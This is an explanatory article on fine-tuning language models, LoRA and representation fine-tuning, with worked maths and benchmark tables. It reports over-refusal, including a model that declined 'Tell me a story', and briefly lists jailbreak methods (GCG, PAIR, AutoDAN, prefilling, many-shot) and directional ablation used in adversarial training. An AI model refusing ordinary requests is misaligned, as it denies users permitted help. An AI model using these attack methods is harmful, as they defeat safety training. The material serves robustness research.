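# Fine-tuning and adversarial training of language models through their internal representations

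## What do fine-tuning and adversarial training do to a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the network on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt the model to a task or a way of answering. Adversarial training is a form of fine-tuning in which the developer looks for a change that makes the model fail, then trains the model to behave properly despite that change.

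Fine-tuning a language model normally changes its weights, and adversarial training normally starts from altered text. Either method can instead modify the model's hidden representations, which are the numbers it computes between its input and output.

### From text to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Braun (2026) uses the word "cat" as an example in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokeniser turns the word into its entry number in a fixed vocabulary, say 1777. An embedding matrix, which works as a lookup table, turns 1777 into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the passage, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. After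 the last layer, another matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A hidden representation, or activation, is the model's vector for one token at one layer. Its length, d, is the same at every layer. Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta used in many of the experiments below, has 32 layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and d = 4,096, according to *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024). A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 representations, one per token after each layer, and each is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

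Layers add to a representation and do not replace it. For each token:

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for the running total of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The same is true of a vector that a researcher adds, so an edit at one layer can change everything the model computes afterwards.

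### Concepts as directions

Many concepts seem to lie along directions in this space. A direction is a vector f of length 1, and the dot product of h and f (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) gives the size of h's component along f. For example, in a toy model with d = 3, if h = (2, 1, 3) and f = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. If f is the direction for positive sentiment, the 2 measures how positive the text is at that token. The rest of the representation, h − 2f = (0.8, −0.6, 3), is perpendicular to f.

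Adding 3f gives (3.8, 3.4, 3) and raises the component along f from 2 to 5. A fixed vector added this way is called a steering vector. Subtracting 2f gives (0.8, −0.6, 3) and reduces the component to zero, which is called directional ablation. Both edits are interventions, functions that overwrite chosen representations at given layers and token positions while the model runs. Several directions together span a subspace, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it.

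The claim that concepts behave like this is the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that the dot product should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the property. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides an example by comparing a model's average activations in its default role with its activations when it plays other characters. On the axis along which the roles differ most, the default assistant is 3% of the range from one end. On the next nine axes, it is well inside the range.

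Braun considers the strong version of the hypothesis, that nearly all concepts have their own clean directions, almost certainly false for these models, because some concepts appear to lie on curved or nested shapes. The weak version, that some concepts have approximate directions, has plenty of support. Researchers have found single vectors that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and moving activations along those vectors changes the model's behaviour. Directions also overlap, and Braun cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

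### Full fine-tuning and its cheaper relatives

In full fine-tuning, the developer gives the model a prompt, compares its probabilities with the wanted answer, and computes a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would make that answer more likely. The developer then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process. This takes a lot of memory and storage for large models. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report that full fine-tuning of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, and each adapted copy took up 350 gigabytes. Much of the GPU memory is used by the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps a record of past gradients for each weight it adjusts.

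Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids this by training a small number of parameters and freezing the rest. There are four main families.

Adapters are small modules added between a model's existing layers. They work well but add computation each time the model runs. Hu and colleagues found that they increased latency by 21% to 30% on GPT-2 medium when it handled one request at a time.

Prompt-based methods put trained vectors in front of the user's text, where ordinary token embeddings would go. These vectors use up part of the model's input length and are hard to train. One variant also replaces the activations at those positions after every layer, so it already edits representations.

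Many layers compute Wx + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a bias vector. Bias-only tuning trains only b.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. A reduces the input from d numbers to r, and B expands those r numbers back to d. The rank r is small, often 8 or less. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists the attention matrices in Llama-2 7B as 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 weights each. At rank 8, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 parameters, 256 times fewer. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, the developer can add BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

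Hu and colleagues compared the families on GPT-3 with two tasks, turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

| Method on GPT-3 | Trained parameters (millions) | WikiSQL accuracy (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,255.8 | 73.8 | 89.5 |
| Bias-only | 14.2 | 71.3 | 91.0 |
| Prompt-based, input only | 3.2 | 63.1 | 88.6 |
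| Prompt-based, every layer | 20.2 | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Adapters | 7.1 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Adapters | 40.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 |
| LoRA | 4.7 | 73.4 | 91.7 |
| LoRA | 37.7 | 74.0 | 91.6 |

Scores on WikiSQL vary by about half a point between runs, so LoRA and full fine-tuning perform about equally on it, and LoRA does better on MNLI. The rank hardly mattered: with LoRA on two of the attention matrices in each layer, rank 1 scored 73.4 on WikiSQL and rank 64 scored 73.5. For these tasks, the useful change to a very large matrix fitted into one or two directions. Hu and colleagues thought some other tasks, such as one in a language absent from the original training, would probably need a much higher rank.

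LoRA remains the standard method. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 later versions and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matched or beat most of them. It still reports a gap to full fine-tuning on complex tasks. *ReFT* (2024) instead freezes every weight and trains interventions on the model's representations. The best known of these interventions is LoReFT.

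### Refusal training and the contest with an adversary

Developers also fine-tune models to decline harmful requests. In one common form of refusal training, each example has a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The training loss has a "toward" term, which makes the refusal more likely, and an "away" term, which makes the harmful answer less likely. Developers also add ordinary helpful conversations, because a model trained only on refusals can end up declining everything. Declining harmless requests is a problem called over-refusal. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that one heavily trained model would not respond to "Tell me a story".

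Refusal training on plain requests leaves gaps. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training taught it to refuse, and adversarial training puts the search for such failures inside the training itself. Its usual mathematical form is a contest between two loops:

minimise over θ the average of ( maximise over δ in T(x) the loss L(f(x + δ), y) )

Here θ is the model's weights, f the model, x the input and y the desired answer. The adversary's perturbation is δ, and T(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those below a certain size. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and searches T(x) for the δ that maximizes the loss. The outer loop then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and the inner loop starts again on the updated model. For language models, the inner loop usually has the narrower aim of making one particular harmful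 answer as likely as possible.

The gain in robustness depends on the attack in the inner loop. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated their training on Google's Gemma model without the attack, robustness did not improve. They also trained seven Gemma models with different settings, including the permitted size of the attack, and larger attacks tended to produce more robust but less useful models.

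The inner loop takes fairly little compute for images, because pixel values are continuous and a gradient shows which small change raises the loss fastest. Text has no such small changes, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the adversary has to try out substitutions. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible values. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, a method that builds a text search into training. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) for each adversarial example in R2D2. Their own method needs 10, because it shifts the token embeddings, which are continuous. One update of the weights took 3.2 seconds with their method and 1,568 seconds with R2D2, which used a batch four times as large.

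### Attacks and measures

The experiments in later sections use a small set of attacks and tests again and again.

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| Direct request | The harmful request as it stands, with no disguise |
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | An automated, gradient-guided search for a string of tokens to attach to the request |
| PAIR | A second language model that rewrites the request over several attempts |
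| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm that breeds jailbreak prompts |
| Prefilling | An attack that supplies the opening words of the model's own answer |
| Many-shot | A long prompt full of examples of compliance |
| ASR (attack success rate) | The share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, according to a judge |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, as a test of knowledge |
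| MT-Bench | Open-ended conversation tasks, with a language model as the grader |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that look harmful on the surface, as a test of over-refusal |

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Another program normally judges whether an attack succeeded, and its verdict depends on details such as the length of the answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could change the rate by up to 30%, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked their judge by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it marked as successful had failed.

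The usefulness scores can be misleading too. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers usually run MMLU without the chat format that real users get. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well.

### Both as changes to activations

A weight matrix acts on a representation by multiplying it, so a change to the matrix is also a change to the vector that comes out. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to write several methods in one form. Suppose a step in the network computes Wh + b. If training changes W by ΔW and b by Δb, the output shifts by

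Δh = ΔW h + Δb

LoRA's shift, BAh, depends on the incoming representation h, while a steering vector adds the same shift, Δb, for every token.

The match is not exact across a whole layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to weights and small changes to activations have closely related effects, but that each can do things the other cannot. Changing an MLP's weights alters only what the MLP adds to the residual stream, not what is already there. Editing the activations after the layer changes the sum of these two parts and generally cannot treat them separately.

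The adversary's perturbation has the same form, with Δh = δ added to the token embeddings or to the activations of a later layer. The trainer learns one rule for Δh that makes wanted answers more likely, and the rule applies to every future input. The adversary instead computes a new Δh for each training prompt, within a size limit, to make the wanted answer less likely or a harmful one more likely, and discards it after the weights are updated.

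## How can edits to a few directions replace changes to the weights?

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) keeps a model's weights frozen and trains interventions on its hidden representations. Its best-known form is LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace ReFT. The LoReFT formula comes from interpretability research, where a similar edit tests what a network stores along a given direction.

### Swapping part of a representation

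In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies some hidden values from the source run into the base run. If the copied values hold one fact about the source, the output should change as if that fact alone had changed in the base input.

Copying single neurons (entries of the vector) can miss what a network has learned, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed with a toy network. It decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

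h₁ = 0.940 x₁ − 0.342 x₂

h₂ = 0.342 x₁ + 0.940 x₂

and the answer is "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. The base input (0, 1) gives h = (−0.342, 0.940) and a total of −1.20, so "false". The source input (1, 1) gives (0.598, 1.282) and a total of 0.08, so "true". If the first neuron held the first input, copying it from source to base would turn (0, 1) into (1, 1) and the answer into "true". The total is instead 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false".

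The network represents the first input, x₁, along a direction that mixes the two neurons, f = (0.940, 0.342). The dot product of f with the base representation is 0, and with the source representation it is 1, matching the value of x₁ in each case. Adding (1 − 0)f to the base representation gives (0.598, 1.282), which changes the answer to "true".

This edit is a distributed interchange intervention (DII). Geiger and colleagues rotate the representation into new coordinates, overwrite the chosen coordinates with those of the source, and rotate back. They find the rotation by gradient descent. In one test, a small network received four symbols and had to determine whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With the learned rotation, every edit affected the output as predicted by a simple step-by-step algorithm for the task.

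A full rotation of a d-dimensional space has d perpendicular unit vectors, u₁ to u_d, which makes it expensive to learn. *RAVEL* (2024), which compares methods for separating the different facts in a model's representations, learns only the few vectors that span the swapped subspace. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same. The algebra allows this because the coordinates that stay put cancel out. If h is the base representation, s the source representation and r the number of swapped coordinates, then

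result = (u₁·s)u₁ + … + (u_r·s)u_r + (the rest of h)

= h + (u₁·s − u₁·h)u₁ + … + (u_r·s − u_r·h)u_r

The last line uses only r of the d vectors. Stacking them as the rows of a matrix R, with r rows and d columns, gives the compact form:

DII(h, s, R) = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Here Rh lists the r components of h along the chosen directions, and Rs lists those of the source. Rᵀ, which is R with its rows turned into columns, converts the r differences back into a vector of length d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, R has 32,768 entries, while the full rotation would have 16,777,216.

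### Replacing the source with a trained target

A developer who wants to fine-tune a model has prompts and correct answers, but no second prompt whose activations would lead the model to the right answer on the first. The formula needs very little from the source, though. It uses s only through Rs, which is r numbers. *ReFT* computes those r numbers from h itself, with a trained linear function Wh + b, and the result is LoReFT:

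Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R sets the directions along which the edit can change h. W, which also has r rows and d columns, sets how the target components depend on the current representation h. The bias b is a list of r constants. The part in brackets is the target components minus their current values, so the edit moves h exactly to the target along each direction.

For example, take a model with d = 3 and an edit of rank 1, with R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 1, 0) and b = 0.5. For h = (2, 1, 3):

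- the current component is Rh = 2
- the target is Wh + b = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5
- the difference is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5
- the edited representation is (2, 1, 3) − 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (1.5, 1, 3)

Another token with h = (2, 4, 3) has the same first entry but a target of 4.5, so the edit changes h to (4.5, 4, 3). The edit reads the second entry and writes to the first. In a trained model, W can read any mixture of the 4,096 entries.

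The rows of R are orthonormal (each has length 1 and they are perpendicular to each other), so RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the formula by R then gives RΦ(h) = Rh + Wh + b − Rh = Wh + b, so the edited components equal their targets exactly. The edit doesn't change anything perpendicular to the rows. If the rows aren't orthonormal, the edit can miss the target. With R = (2, 0, 0) in the example above, Rh is 4, the difference is −2.5, and the edited representation is (−3, 1, 3). RΦ(h) is then −6 instead of 1.5.

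Orthonormal rows also let a developer divide the subspace into parts that do not overwrite each other. *ReFT* split a rank-8 edit into two groups of four directions. One group was trained to complete English sentences in German and the other to follow instructions in English. With both groups switched on, the model answered English questions with lists of advice in German. The evidence is a few sample answers, which show that such combinations can work but not how often.

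*ReFT* also defines a simpler version, DiReFT:

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT drops LoReFT's requirement that the rows be orthonormal and its subtraction of Rh, which makes training faster. Its formula, h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), adds to the current component instead of replacing it. With W₂ = (1, 0, 0), W₁ = (0, 1, 0) and b = 0.5, the representation (2, 1, 3) becomes (3.5, 1, 3).

The two versions can still produce the same edits. Any W₂ᵀ factors into RᵀS, where R has orthonormal rows and S is an r-by-r matrix, so a DiReFT edit is a LoReFT edit with W = SW₁ + R and bias Sb. In the example, R = (1, 0, 0) and S = 1, so W = (1, 1, 0) and the target is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, as before. They differ in how training searches the possible edits, and DiReFT scored slightly lower in most of the paper's tests.

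### Training the edit

The trained parameters are R, W and b. For tasks in which the model writes text, the loss is the usual one for language models:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer, and p is the probability the model assigns with the edit in place. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have predicted different ones. If it assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the tokens of a two-token answer, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. For classification, the developer also trains a small output layer that turns the first token's final representation into a probability for each class.

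The gradient passes back through the frozen layers to the edited representation. Suppose it is g = (−1, 2, 0) there, so raising the first entry would lower the loss and raising the second would increase it. With the edit from the worked example, the gradient for b is Rg = −1, and the gradient for W is Rg times h, or −1 × (2, 1, 3). A step of size 0.1 raises b from 0.5 to 0.6 and changes W from (0, 1, 0) to (0.2, 1.1, 0.3). With R fixed, the new target for this token is 0.4 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.0, up from 1.5. The 2 in g doesn't affect W or b, because the edit cannot change the second entry. It does affect the gradient for R, and updating R can change the direction of the edit.

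LoRA starts training from the unaltered model, but LoReFT does so only when W = R and b = 0. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that LoReFT's own library, pyreft, initializes W and b randomly. At the first training step, the edit therefore replaces part of each chosen representation with a random function of that representation, and training has to repair this as well as learn the task.

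### Where and when the edit applies

*ReFT* defines an intervention by its function Φ, a set of token positions P, and a layer l. The model computes layer l as usual, replaces the representation h at each position in P with Φ(h), and passes the results to layer l + 1. A full ReFT method is a set of such interventions, no two of which edit the same position at the same layer.

In practice, the developer applies the edits to the first p and last s tokens of the prompt. With p = s = 5 and a 100-token prompt, these are tokens 1 to 5 and 96 to 100. If the prompt is too short to hold both groups, the method caps each at half the prompt, so a six-token prompt has three tokens in each group. Editing one position always did worse than editing several in the paper's tuning runs, but editing too many could slow training.

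These edits apply only to the prompt's tokens, but they affect the whole answer. At each layer, the attention part computes a key and a value for every token. The key helps determine how much later tokens read from that token, and the value is what they read. The program stores these keys and values in a cache. An edit after layer 10 changes the keys and values that layers 11 and above compute for that token, so the model uses altered cache entries when it generates each word of the answer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this indirect editing of the cache as the main way that prompt-only edits work.

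An edit after the last layer can therefore do very little. No later layer uses it, so it changes only the prediction at its own position. The answer uses only one prediction from the prompt tokens, the one at the final token, which gives the answer's first word.

### Counting the parameters

R has rd entries, W has rd and b has r, so each intervention has

2rd + r

trained parameters. At rank 8 with d = 4,096, this is 65,536 + 8 = 65,544. The settings that *ReFT* chose for LLaMA-7B, on its sets of reasoning tasks, were rank 8 in all 32 layers, with one intervention per layer that every edited position shares. The total is 32 × 65,544 = 2,097,408 parameters. A "7B" model of this family has about 6.74 billion weights, so the share is 0.031%, the same figure that the paper reports. The 13B model has d = 5,120 and 40 layers, and the formula gives 3,277,120 parameters, or 0.025%, which also agrees.

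The formula also fits a much smaller experiment, in which *ReFT* trained one rank-4 intervention after layer 15, on the last prompt token only. The intervention had 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 32,772 parameters.

DiReFT had the same total number of parameters. Its chosen settings were rank 16 in only eight layers, with separate interventions for the first 11 tokens and the last 11, which gives 2 × 8 × (2 × 16 × 4,096 + 16) = 2,097,408.

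At the same rank, one LoReFT intervention has slightly more parameters than a LoRA edit to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix (eight more at rank 8), because it also has b. LoReFT saves parameters by making one low-rank edit per layer, whereas LoRA usually changes several matrices in each layer, often at a higher rank. In *ReFT*'s comparison on LLaMA-7B, the number of parameters LoRA trained was 0.826% of the number of weights in the model, about 27 times as many as LoReFT trained.

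Some of LoReFT's parameters are redundant. Li and colleagues calculate that the possible edits form a space of r(2d + 1 − r) dimensions, which is 65,480 at rank 8, or 64 fewer than the parameter count. The difference arises partly because R's rows must be orthonormal and partly because different parameters can describe the same edit. In the worked example, changing the signs of R, W and b gives a current component of −2, a target of −1.5 and the same result, (1.5, 1, 3). At higher ranks, rotating the rows of R within their subspace, and applying the same rotation to W and b, also leaves the edit unchanged. A single row of a trained R therefore need not represent any one concept, because the edit determines only the subspace that the rows span.

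### Special cases

Several steering edits are special cases of LoReFT with particular values of W and b. The table uses rank 1, with R = f = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3), as in the earlier example of a sentiment direction, so the component of h along f is 2.

| W | b | What the edit does | New component | New representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | Nothing | 2 | (2, 1, 3) |
| R | 3 | Adds the fixed vector 3f | 5 | (3.8, 3.4, 3) |
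| 0 | 0 | Directional ablation | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) |
| 0 | 5 | Sets the component to 5 | 5 | (3.8, 3.4, 3) |
| 0.5R | 0 | Halves the component | 1 | (1.4, 0.2, 3) |
| −R | 0 | Reverses the component | −2 | (−0.4, −2.2, 3) |

When W = R, the terms Wh and −Rh cancel, leaving h + Rᵀb, which adds the steering vector Rᵀb to h. Bao and colleagues write this as h + αv, where v is the steering direction and α the steering factor. If v has length 1, α is LoReFT's b. LoReFT can express any steering vector this way, with R set to the vector divided by its length and b set to the length. One common method, activation addition, gets the vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting prompt, then multiplying the difference by a constant.

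When W = 0 and b = 0, the formula reduces to h − RᵀRh, so the edit removes h's component in the subspace. If R is a single direction, this edit is the directional ablation that some researchers use as the attack in adversarial training.

When W = 0 and b = c, the edit replaces the current component with c. In the table, adding 3f and setting the component to 5 give the same result for this token but not for others. For a token with h = (0, 0, 3), whose component along f is 0, adding 3f gives (1.8, 2.4, 3), and setting the component to 5 gives (3, 4, 3). Adding a steering vector keeps the differences between tokens along f, while setting a fixed target erases them.

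In full LoReFT, the target varies with the whole of h, which seems to matter for harder tasks. When *ReFT* trained the restricted forms on arithmetic problems, LLaMA-7B averaged 31.3% with the steering-vector form and 37.1% with the fixed target, compared with 42.6% with full LoReFT. However, the restricted forms had half as many parameters as full LoReFT and used settings tuned for it.

Some steering edits fall outside the LoReFT formula. One adds cf when the component of h along f is positive and subtracts cf when it is negative. No choice of W and b can do this, because Wh + b changes continuously with h. Another edit, RED, multiplies each entry of h by its own trained number and adds a trained vector. Rescaling all 4,096 entries by different amounts needs an edit of rank 4,096, so a low-rank LoReFT can only approximate it. Both edits are still ReFT interventions, because the ReFT definition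 allows any function Φ.

### LoRA on the residual stream

Rearranging the LoReFT formula brings out its relation to LoRA:

Φ(h) = (I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. It corresponds to the frozen matrix W₀ in LoRA's W₀ + BA, while Rᵀ corresponds to B and W − R to A. Li and colleagues therefore describe LoReFT, for a single token at a single layer, as LoRA on an identity matrix that the original network does not contain. LoReFT's bias is more restricted than an ordinary trained bias, because Rᵀb must be a combination of the r chosen directions.

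The identity matrix has to be added to the model because no weights multiply the residual stream as it passes from one layer to the next. LoRA modifies an existing weight matrix, so a developer can apply it to the matrix that writes the attention output, for example, but not to the stream itself.

The two methods also compute their changes from different inputs. LoRA on that attention matrix uses the matrix's input, which is information that attention has just gathered from other tokens. LoReFT uses the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and it can remove what an earlier layer added.

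Edits and weight changes also differ in which tokens they affect. A changed weight matrix acts on every token in the prompt and the answer, whereas LoReFT's edits can apply to just the first few tokens at one layer and just the last few at another. Existing frameworks for parameter-efficient fine-tuning could not express this, and *ReFT* gives that as the main reason for treating representation fine-tuning as a separate family.

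### When an edit can be merged into the weights

A developer can merge a trained LoRA into the frozen weights, but generally not a LoReFT edit, mainly because LoReFT edits only selected token positions. A weight matrix multiplies every token's vector by the same numbers and has no separate input for position. If tokens 3 and 50 have the same representation at some layer and the edit covers only token 3, a merged matrix would have to turn one vector into two different results. The one narrow exception is a fixed vector added at one position before the first layer. Some models keep a table of trained position vectors that they add to the embeddings, and the fixed vector can go into that table. Llama models have no such table.

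An edit at every position still runs into the structure of the layers. In Llama and many other models, each part of a layer reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original:

new h = h + F(n(h))

Each attention or MLP step computes h + F(n(h)), where h is a token's vector in the residual stream, F is the attention part or the MLP, and n is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Llama's version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a trained number called a gain. If M is the matrix of a LoReFT edit with b = 0, the edited model computes Mh + F(n(Mh)). The first term, Mh, stays in the residual stream, where there is no weight matrix to absorb M.

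In the term F(n(Mh)), the normalisation n comes between M and the weights at the input of F, so merging M into those weights would apply it after n instead of before. For example, let M remove the first entry of a two-dimensional vector, and let n scale vectors to length 1, which differs from RMSNorm without gains only by a constant factor. For h = (3, 4), removing the entry and then normalising gives (0, 1), whereas normalising first gives (0.6, 0.8), and removing the entry then leaves (0, 0.8). For h = (0, 4), both orders give (0, 1). To make up for the change of order, the weights would have to multiply (0, 0.8) by 1.25 and (0, 1) by 1, and a fixed matrix cannot do both.

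Li and colleagues work out which edits do merge when they apply at every position.

| Edit | Model | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Any LoReFT edit of the embeddings, before the first layer | Separate embedding and output matrices | The embedding table, with each row replaced by its edited version |
| Adding a fixed vector after a layer | A bias in the last matrix of the layer | That bias |
| Scaling and shifting each entry separately | Normalisation after each addition to the stream | The normalisation's own gains and shifts |
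| Rotating or reflecting the representation | RMSNorm before each part of a layer, and separate embedding and output matrices | The embedding table and the weights of all earlier layers |

A fixed vector is easy to merge into the model because the layer's last step is an addition, and the next normalisation receives the same sum either way. Llama models have no biases, so the developer would have to add one. The bias adds almost no computation but changes the model's architecture.

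Where normalisation comes after the residual addition, its output is the residual stream. Normalisation has already multiplied each entry by a gain and added a shift, so an edit that scales and shifts the entries again can be merged into those two values. For example, if the gain is 2 and the shift is 1, an edit that multiplies by 3 and adds 0.5 changes them to 6 and 3.5.

Rotations and reflections can be merged into the weights for a different reason. They preserve a vector's length, so applying them before or after RMSNorm without its gains gives the same result. The developer first moves the gains into the matrices that read the normalised vector, then applies the rotation or reflection to everything that the earlier layers read and write. The edit with W = −R and b = 0 can be merged this way because it reverses a component, which is a reflection. Directional ablation cannot, because it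 shortens the vector.

Li and colleagues know of no way to merge a general LoReFT edit inside the network exactly into the weights, even when the edit applies to every token. But their rules apply to one part of the network at a time, so some coordinated change to all the weights might still reproduce the edit.

An unmerged edit has to run alongside the model, but it adds little arithmetic. At rank 8, computing Rh, Wh and the final multiplication by Rᵀ takes 3 × 8 × 4,096 = 98,304 multiplications for each edited token at each layer, compared with about 200 million for the layer's own weight matrices. The number of edited positions is fixed, so the extra arithmetic does not grow with the length of the prompt or the answer. Removing the edit restores the original model exactly, because its weights never changed.

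## How does representation fine-tuning compare with LoRA and full fine-tuning?

In the 2024 experiments that introduced LoReFT, it did better than LoRA on commonsense questions and instruction following, worse on arithmetic, and about as well on language-understanding tasks. It trained far fewer parameters than LoRA in these experiments. Later results from other groups are more mixed, and LoRA probably does better with careful tuning than the 2024 comparison suggested.

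### The 2024 experiments

*ReFT* used four kinds of test:

- **Commonsense reasoning.** Each model trained on a pool of questions from eight datasets, on subjects such as everyday physics, social situations and school science. It had to pick an answer directly, without writing out any reasoning.
- **Arithmetic.** Each model trained on word problems with step-by-step solutions, then solved problems from four datasets. Only the final answer counted.
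- **Instruction following.** Llama-2 7B trained on highly rated chatbot answers. GPT-4 then compared its replies to the Alpaca-Eval prompts with those of an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons it won.
- **GLUE.** This is a set of eight language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models were two versions of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 350 million weights.

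The table gives the average scores. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and the direction of the weights separately. A dash means there was no comparison.

| Test | Model | LoReFT | DoRA | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (%) | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
| Commonsense (%) | LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 81.5 | 80.5 | – |
| Commonsense (%) | Llama-2 7B | 81.8 | 79.7 | 77.6 | – |
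| Commonsense (%) | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 85.2 | 80.8 | – |
| Arithmetic (%) | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | – | 46.9 | – |
| Arithmetic (%) | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | – | 51.1 | – |
| Alpaca-Eval win rate (%) | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | – | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | – | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | – | 88.1 | 88.6 |

About half of LoReFT's lead over DoRA on LLaMA-7B came from a single dataset, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best ending for a passage. LoReFT scored 93.1 there, DoRA 84.8 and LoRA 78.1. On the other seven datasets, LoReFT's margin over DoRA ranged from −2.1 to +3.4 points.

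LoReFT still had an instruction-following win rate of 81.9% when trained on 1,000 examples, about 1/64 of the full set. Training took 18 minutes on one GPU.

The largest gap in LoRA's favour was on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems. LLaMA-7B scored 26.0% with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA. The gap was only slightly smaller for the 13B model, which scored 38.1% with LoReFT and 47.5% with LoRA.

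### Why arithmetic went the other way

*ReFT* suggests that LoReFT has trouble with arithmetic because the problems are harder and the answers are longer. LoReFT edits only prompt tokens, so as the answer grows, the edited tokens become a smaller share of the text the model reads. Commonsense answers are only a few tokens long, too short for this to matter much.

The instruction-following result counts somewhat against this explanation, because those answers were long too. However, a chat reply can still be good despite a small mistake, while one wrong step usually makes an arithmetic solution wrong.

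In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, which introduces their method BREP, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in newer models. They trained each model on 5,000 examples and tested it on GSM8K and other datasets.

| Model | Untuned (%) | LoRA (%) | LoReFT (%) | BREP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.0 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
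| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.3 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 95.4 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.1 | 95.1 | 87.1 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.5 | 96.6 | 88.5 | 96.8 |

LoReFT made all five models worse at GSM8K. These models already had instruction training and did well without further tuning, so the experiment mostly measures how much each method harms performance. On a harder set of competition problems, LoRA also lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score, from 59.8% to 43.7%, and LoReFT lowered it to 42.6%.

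Liang and colleagues attribute the problem to too much editing, whereas *ReFT* attributes it to too little. They studied an edit that, like RED, rescales and shifts every entry of the representation and also applies to the tokens of the answer. They found the direction along which a model encodes the size of numbers, and pushed activations along it while the model added four-digit numbers. A push of more than 0.04 caused over five errors per 1,000 sums, and more than 1,000 of the trained edit's shifts were larger than that. They argue that these errors build up as the answer gets longer. But only 21 of the model's errors (18.4%) involved confused or forgotten numbers, so most had other causes.

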